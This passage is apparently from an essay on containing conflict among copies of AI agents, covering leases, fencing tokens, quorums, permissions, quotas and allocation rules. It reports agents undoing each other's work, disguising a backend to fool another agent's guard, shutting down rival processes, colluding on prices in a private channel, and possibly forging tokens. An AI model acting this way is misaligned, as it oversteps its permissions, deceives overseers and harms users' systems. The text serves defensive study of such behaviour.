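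The benefit of extra attempts depends on how much they differ. Suppose the quality of an attempt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. One attempt averages 50, and the best of three independent attempts averages 75. If there is a 60% chance that all three copies produce the same thing, the best averages only 60. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose to build ray tracers, which render images by simulating light, or compilers that can compile themselves. Agents with similar projects also had similar failures. Giving each copy a different approach should make extra attempts more useful.

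Isolation also prevents copies from helping each other. In another experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. Running on Mythos Preview, the 45 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million.

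About half of the group's findings lay outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Within that code, agents found flaws at a similar rate per token under both methods. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so an operator could find more flaws by using both. Neither method made the agents rivals, because when one agent found a flaw, there were still others to find.

### When copies should not share a goal

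Some copies are useful because they do not benefit from each other's success. In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a copy that reviews code should gain from finding faults the writer missed.

Suppose a reviewer earns 10 for reporting a real fault, the writer loses 10, and the check takes 2 units of the reviewer's effort. If the trainers pool a fraction a of the two scores, reporting the fault changes the reviewer's score by

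8(1 − a) − a = 8 − 9a

When a is above 0.89, the reviewer does better by approving the code unread. Trainers who want copies to cooperate on a project can pool the scores of the copies that build it, but they should score the reviewer separately.

Giving copies the same goal also removes a safeguard if the goal is wrong. For example, if every copy's goal is to make a program pass its tests, none of them has a reason to report another copy for cheating on the tests.

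Copies that share a good goal can still fail together. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, which pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running on the other models in 17–36%. The agents had no reason to hide anything, but they tended not to mention what only they knew, or not to press it once the group seemed to agree.

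## How can deployments keep copies from fighting over one thing?

An operator can limit what copies are able to do to each other even when it cannot change their goals. The copies' instructions may come from different customers, or training may have made them competitive. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares retraining agents to teaching drivers, and changing their surroundings to building roundabouts and traffic lights.

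Many of the necessary tools already exist, because engineers have spent decades working out how to keep identical programs from interfering with each other. For example, companies often run the same program on several servers so that one can take over if another fails, but they allow only one at a time to write to the database.

### Locks, leases and late writes

A lock records which program may currently use something. Before changing a file, a program requests the lock from a lock service, and waits if another program has it.

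If a copy crashes while holding a lock on a file, no other copy can ever use the file. A lease avoids this by giving its holder certain rights only "for a limited period of time" (Gray and Cheriton, *Leases*, 1989). Shorter leases mean less waiting after a crash but more messages to renew them. In the file system studied in *Leases*, a ten-second lease on an unshared file cut this traffic to a tenth of what it would be if programs checked with the server before every read. A language model may reason for minutes between actions, so it would need a longer lease, and other copies would wait longer if it crashed.

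A holder may also fail to notice that its lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that takes a lease and then freezes while the system clears unused memory, which has sometimes taken minutes. The lease expires and a second program takes over. When the first program resumes, it keeps writing and corrupts the second's work. Checking the time before each write does not prevent this, because the program may freeze just after the check, or the network may deliver the write late. In one incident at GitHub, messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

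The solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the service grants the lease. In Kleppmann's example, the first program gets 33 and the second gets 34. Each program sends its number with every write. Once the storage server has processed a write numbered 34, it rejects any write numbered 33.

If the server knows only the numbers it has seen, a late write numbered 33 still gets through when the new holder has not written anything yet. Google's lock service, Chubby, prevents this by letting the server look up whether a token is still valid. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) says that adding a simple form of token to an existing system takes only two new statements and one extra parameter.

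Kleppmann advises engineers to ask what would happen if a lock failed. If two copies try to prove the same lemma, the operator only wastes some computing time, so a simple lock is enough. If two copies install different programs on one server at once, they may leave it unusable, so the operator needs tokens as well.

Chubby's locks are advisory, so a program can open a file without holding its lock. Google's developers accepted this partly because a faulty or malicious program could do damage in many other ways. But an agent determined to install its own version may ignore an advisory lock, so the server should refuse every write that lacks a valid token.

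### Electing a leader

Angluin proved that identical processors need chance or some difference between them to choose a leader. Raft, a widely used method that Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014) introduced in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, uses chance. The leader sends regular messages to the other servers. Each of them waits for a random time, for instance between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and if it receives no message, it becomes a candidate, votes for itself and requests votes from the others. Each server votes once per election, for the first eligible candidate that requests its vote. To win, a candidate needs votes from a majority of all the servers, with crashed servers counted in the total.

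If the leader of three servers crashes, the other two each wait a random time before requesting votes. When a request takes 15 milliseconds to arrive, there is an 81% chance that their waits end at least 15 milliseconds apart, so one server's request reaches the other before it becomes a candidate too. If both become candidates at the same time, each votes for itself, neither wins, and both wait for new random times.

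Each election starts a new term, whose number works much like a fencing token. Servers reject messages from an earlier term, and an old leader steps down when it receives a message from a later one. Two candidates cannot both win a majority of the same five servers, so each term has at most one leader. The group can keep working after losing any two servers.

Raft assumes that servers may stop working but won't cheat. Rival copies would have a reason to cheat, since a copy that wants to lead gains nothing by voting for another. If three copies always vote for themselves, none gets the second vote it needs to win.

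Burrows describes a lock service as a "generic electorate", because its servers can decide for programs that are too few to form a majority. Such a service would also suit rival copies, because the servers that vote are not competing for the lock, so there is no reason for their votes to favour any of the copies.

### Servers that shut each other down

When two servers in a cluster lose contact, neither can detect whether the other has crashed or only the connection has failed. If both keep running, they may corrupt their shared data, a failure that Red Hat's *Fencing* calls "split brain". To prevent it, one server forces the other to reboot or cuts its power. Engineers call this fencing or STONITH, short for "shoot the other node in the head".

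In a cluster of two, the shooting may never stop. LINBIT's *2-node Pacemaker Clusters* describes how this happens. Suppose servers A and B lose their connection, but each can still reach the other's power switch:

1. A notices first and reboots B.
2. B starts up, gets no answer from A, and treats A as failed.
3. B reboots A.
4. A starts up, gets no answer from B, and reboots it again.

This continues until somebody repairs the network or intervenes. In the mailing-list post *2 node cluster enters deathmatch. Please Help!*, Бойн (2009) reported a "revenge" game between two servers that seemed to go on forever. The servers can also shoot each other at the same moment. SUSE's *Preventing a Fence Race in Split Brain (COROSYNC,PACEMAKER)* warns that this protects the data but stops every service.

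Each server follows a rule that would be right if the other had failed. The three migrating agents were in a similar loop, each repeatedly restoring its own version of the backend.

Requiring a quorum, the minimum number of votes needed to act (normally a majority), breaks the loop. In a cluster of three, a server that restarts and cannot reach the others has only one vote, so it may not shut them down. Andrew Beekhof explained this in *trigger STONITH for testing purposes*, a discussion started by Haxo (2009). Red Hat's *How can I avoid fencing loops with 2 node clusters* also notes that clusters of three or more do not have this problem.

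A majority of two servers is both of them, so under the normal rule, losing one would also stop the other. Two-server clusters therefore let the survivor continue alone, but a server that has just restarted must wait until it reaches its partner. This stops the loop at step 2. But if both servers go down and only one comes back, it will wait until a person confirms that the other is off.

To keep the servers from shutting each other down at the same time, SUSE suggests a random delay. LINBIT prefers a fixed rule that gives a head start to the server running the most services. A random delay works even when the servers run the same number of services, in which case LINBIT's rule favors none of them.

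An operator could apply the same principle to agents by requiring outside confirmation before an agent stops a process that is not its own. The confirmation should not come from a vote among rival copies, because two of three copies could use their majority to shut out the third.

### The migration with a lease and an owner

The operator of the three-language migration could have ordinary software control the backend and hold the only password to the server. The software would also record what each agent intends to change, who owns it, and which user the change is for.

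When the agents register their tasks, the software finds that all three tasks involve replacing the same backend. It notifies each agent of the other two and asks the owner to choose a language. The Python version keeps running in the meantime. Each agent writes its version in its own workspace, and they take turns on a single test server with 30-minute leases.

| Minute | What happens | Test server |
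|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Rust agent gets the lease with token 33 and installs its version | Accepts the write |
| 25 | The Rust agent begins a long stretch of reasoning | Receives nothing |
| 30 | The lease expires, and the Go agent gets token 34 and installs its version | Accepts the write |
| 40 | The Rust agent tries to reinstall its version with token 33 | Refuses the write |
| 60 | The TypeScript agent gets token 35 and installs its version | Accepts the write |
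| 90 | The software sends the owner all three sets of test results | Stands idle |

The owner chooses Go. The software gives only the Go agent a lease on the real server, then closes the other agents' tasks and notifies their users.

A lease alone would not have ended the conflict, because the agents would have taken turns on the real server and the backend would have changed language every half hour. The register and the owner's decision prevent this by giving only one agent a right to the real server. Without the token, the Rust agent would have overwritten the Go version at minute 40, perhaps without detecting that its turn was over.

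The agents' goals still conflict, so each will use whatever influence it has left. The Rust agent might keep renewing its lease to keep the others from testing, or it might send the owner misleading results. The software should therefore limit renewals and run the tests itself.

This arrangement also depends on the owner's attention. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore requests for review that are too frequent or too complicated, so the software should ask the owner only when the register shows a real clash.

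### Locks in the hands of language models

Locks have worked badly when language-model agents had to manage them. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had agents coordinate through a shared file protected by a lock. The agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without taking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor reports in a separate account that more prompting did not help. Leases would have freed the forgotten locks, and tokens would have stopped agents from writing without the lock, but the agents would still have had to wait their turn for a single file.

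Anthropic avoided this bottleneck when it had Claude agents build a compiler together. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git forced the second to choose another. The agents did not have to wait for a shared lock or enforce the claims themselves. Each agent also worked on its own copy of the code. Merging their changes often caused conflicts, but the agents could usually resolve them. According to course slides from UT Austin, any such combination of exclusive claims and separate files would work.

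Sometimes agents cannot work on separate copies of a system because they are changing the live one. Databases have two standard ways to handle this. They can lock whatever a program uses until it finishes, or let all the programs proceed and restart any that conflict. Suppose three agents each need ten minutes with the same data. With locks, they finish after 30 minutes and three attempts. If they all start at once and only one can succeed each time, they also need 30 minutes but make six attempts.

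Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *CoAgent*, tested both methods on language-model agents and found that the methods removed nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. Their own system notifies an agent when another has changed something it relied on. The agent judges whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depended on it. On ten tasks with conflicts, this was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and correctness was within 5% of the one-at-a-time runs.

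This works if the agents try to accommodate each other. If the software notified the Rust agent that somebody had installed Go, the agent might well reinstall Rust as a repair.

### Game-building swarms

Anthropic's game-building experiment shows how well separate workspaces perform when agents have compatible tasks. As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, they merged a smaller share of their proposed changes, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A decline is unsurprising because 10 agents form 45 pairs that could conflict, while 80 form 3,160. But newer models still merged most of their changes in the largest groups, so group size alone does not explain the failures to merge.

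Anthropic also measured how much the agents shared files. An agent's score is the average share of each file that other agents wrote, weighted by how much of the file the agent wrote. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, and an agent that never touches a shared file scores 0.

| Model | Merged its changes? | Shared files? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few in large groups | Yes |
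| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Hardly |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Yes |

An operator could give each agent its own files from the start, which is the division that worked for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. This suits work that splits into independent parts, but somebody still has to make the parts fit together.

Telling the agents how to organise made little difference. In separate prompts, Anthropic told them to form teams, specified the kinds of teams, and made one agent the chief executive. The games were poor in every case, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves. Agents can therefore merge most of their changes and still make a poor product.

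A merge queue might also have helped prevent changes that work separately from breaking the program together, though Anthropic does not describe using one. It tests each change against the newest version of the program and merges the changes one by one. But space in the queue can become scarce. If each test took five minutes, the queue could handle 144 changes in the 12 hours, while the 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980. Agents would also have a reason to submit unfinished work early, because later changes have to fit those already merged.

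### Permissions, quotas and identities

The migrating agents could cut off each other's access because they had administrator rights, which their work didn't require. Each agent only had to read the old program, write in its own workspace and submit a finished version. On Unix-like systems, an ordinary account can stop only its own processes, so separate ordinary accounts would also have protected the mathematics agents that shut each other down in a shared directory.

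Locks need permissions too, because an agent can block others by holding one. Chubby lets a program lock a file only if it may also write to it. Burrows explains that otherwise a program that could only read the file could keep others from changing it.

To keep agents from using up a shared allowance of requests, as the mathematics agents did, the operator needs to set a quota for each agent. Separate accounts would not have stopped them. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents checked for an opening 30 times a second. A limit of one check a minute would have cut the traffic by a factor of 1,800 and removed the advantage of writing a faster program.

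Quotas work only if the operator can tell agents apart. Chan and colleagues propose giving each agent an ID, which is at minimum a unique identifier for one running instance. The ID could also link to certificates showing, for example, which tools the agent can use, and to a person or company that is responsible for its actions. If an agent starts sub-agents, their IDs could point back to it, so the operator could count them all against one quota.

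IDs might also have helped in the migration. If the TypeScript agent's guard program had checked a cryptographic signature, the Rust agent could not have fooled it with a disguised backend. An ID that named an agent's user would have shown the other agents that it was following instructions, though they might still have fought over whose instructions mattered more. But attackers can steal IDs or use them to pick out valuable targets.

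Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. An operator could use them to restore the Python backend after a fight. But only the operator should be able to use rollbacks, since the migrating agents fought by undoing each other's work. Chan and colleagues add that easy rollbacks may make developers and users less careful about supervising their agents.

A shared channel lets agents explain themselves sooner than the migrating agents could by leaving notes in files. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on their prompts, motives and willingness to collaborate. Anthropic's seller agents used a private channel to fix prices, so an operator should be able to read what agents write. Agents can also fight over the channel itself. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026)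 warns that in large groups, agents might learn to flood a channel with messages to get in ahead of their turn.

### Allocating what stays scarce

Even with these measures, some resources are still scarce. Suppose three copies want the same machine tonight and, because their tasks differ, using it is worth 100 to one copy, 60 to another and 30 to the third.

A queue gives the slot to whichever copy asks first. If the order is random, the slot goes to a task worth 63.3 on average. But copies gain by asking often and by asking before they are ready to use the machine.

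A priority rule gives the slot to the most urgent task. This yields the full 100 if the operator can judge urgency independently. If the operator relies on what the copies report, each copy has a reason to claim the highest urgency, and the reports become useless. When slots come up repeatedly, low-priority tasks may also wait forever unless their priority rises the longer they wait.

A lottery also yields 63.3 on average, and it gives copies no reason to hurry or exaggerate, but it does give them a reason to enter more than once. If one of three copies enters twice, its chance rises from 33% to 50%, and with ten entries it reaches 83%. A lottery with no limit on requests is Tullock's contest again, with requests as raffle tickets. If copies give up nothing by sending requests, each will send as many as it can. For repeated slots, taking turns is more reliable, since a copy with a one-in-three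 chance in each draw has a 1.7% chance of losing ten in a row.

In an auction, the copies bid for a slot with credits from the operator. Suppose the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Each copy then does best by bidding what the slot is worth to it. Take a copy that values the slot at 60. If it bids 40, it could lose to a bid of 50, when a bid of 60 would have won the slot for 50. If it bids 90, it could beat a bid of 80 and pay 80 for something worth 60. If three copies bid honestly at 100, 60 and 30, the first wins, pays 60 and gains 40. The operator can hand out the credits again, whereas effort put into a fight is lost.

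The credits must be worth keeping, for instance because they can buy later slots. A copy that cares only about winning today will bid everything it has. Copies can also agree to bid low, as the sellers agreed to charge high prices. An auction is useful only when the copies value the slot differently. If it is worth 100 to all three, they all bid 100 and none gains anything, whereas a lottery would give each 33.3 on average.

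| Rule | What a copy can gain by | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Asking early and often | A limit of one pending request per agent |
| Priority | Exaggerating its urgency | An independent measure of urgency |
| Lottery | Entering more than once | Reliable identities |
| Auction | Agreeing with rivals to bid low | Credits that copies want to keep |

Auctions can also favour users who can afford more credits. Lee and colleagues suggest that if wealthy users' agents keep taking scarce resources such as appointment slots, platforms could use priority queues or cap how much each agent may take.

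### Which measures have been tried on language models?

| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Locks, restarts and notices of conflict | Tests by Lyu and Zhang; Cursor's experience with locks |
| Separate workspaces | Anthropic's game-building and compiler projects |
| Assigned roles or a chief agent | Anthropic's game-building experiment |
| Leases with fencing tokens, elections and quorums | Long use in databases and server clusters |
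| Restricted accounts and quotas | Long use in operating systems |
| Agent IDs and certificates | Proposals by Chan and colleagues, modelled on internet infrastructure |
| Lotteries and auctions for machine time | Theory |

The tests on language models all involved agents that could succeed together, or at least one after another. They show how well these measures prevent accidents, but not whether the measures would restrain a copy that can succeed only if its rivals fail.

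The older tools have a long record, but mostly with programs that do not try to get around them. Gray and Cheriton designed leases to handle crashed machines and lost messages, and Raft assumes similar failures. The migrating agents disguised their programs as each other's, so an operator should expect some agents to look for a valid token when theirs expires. A useful test would be to rerun the migration with leases and tokens but no administrator rights, and count how often the agents try to forge a token, steal one or reach the server another way.
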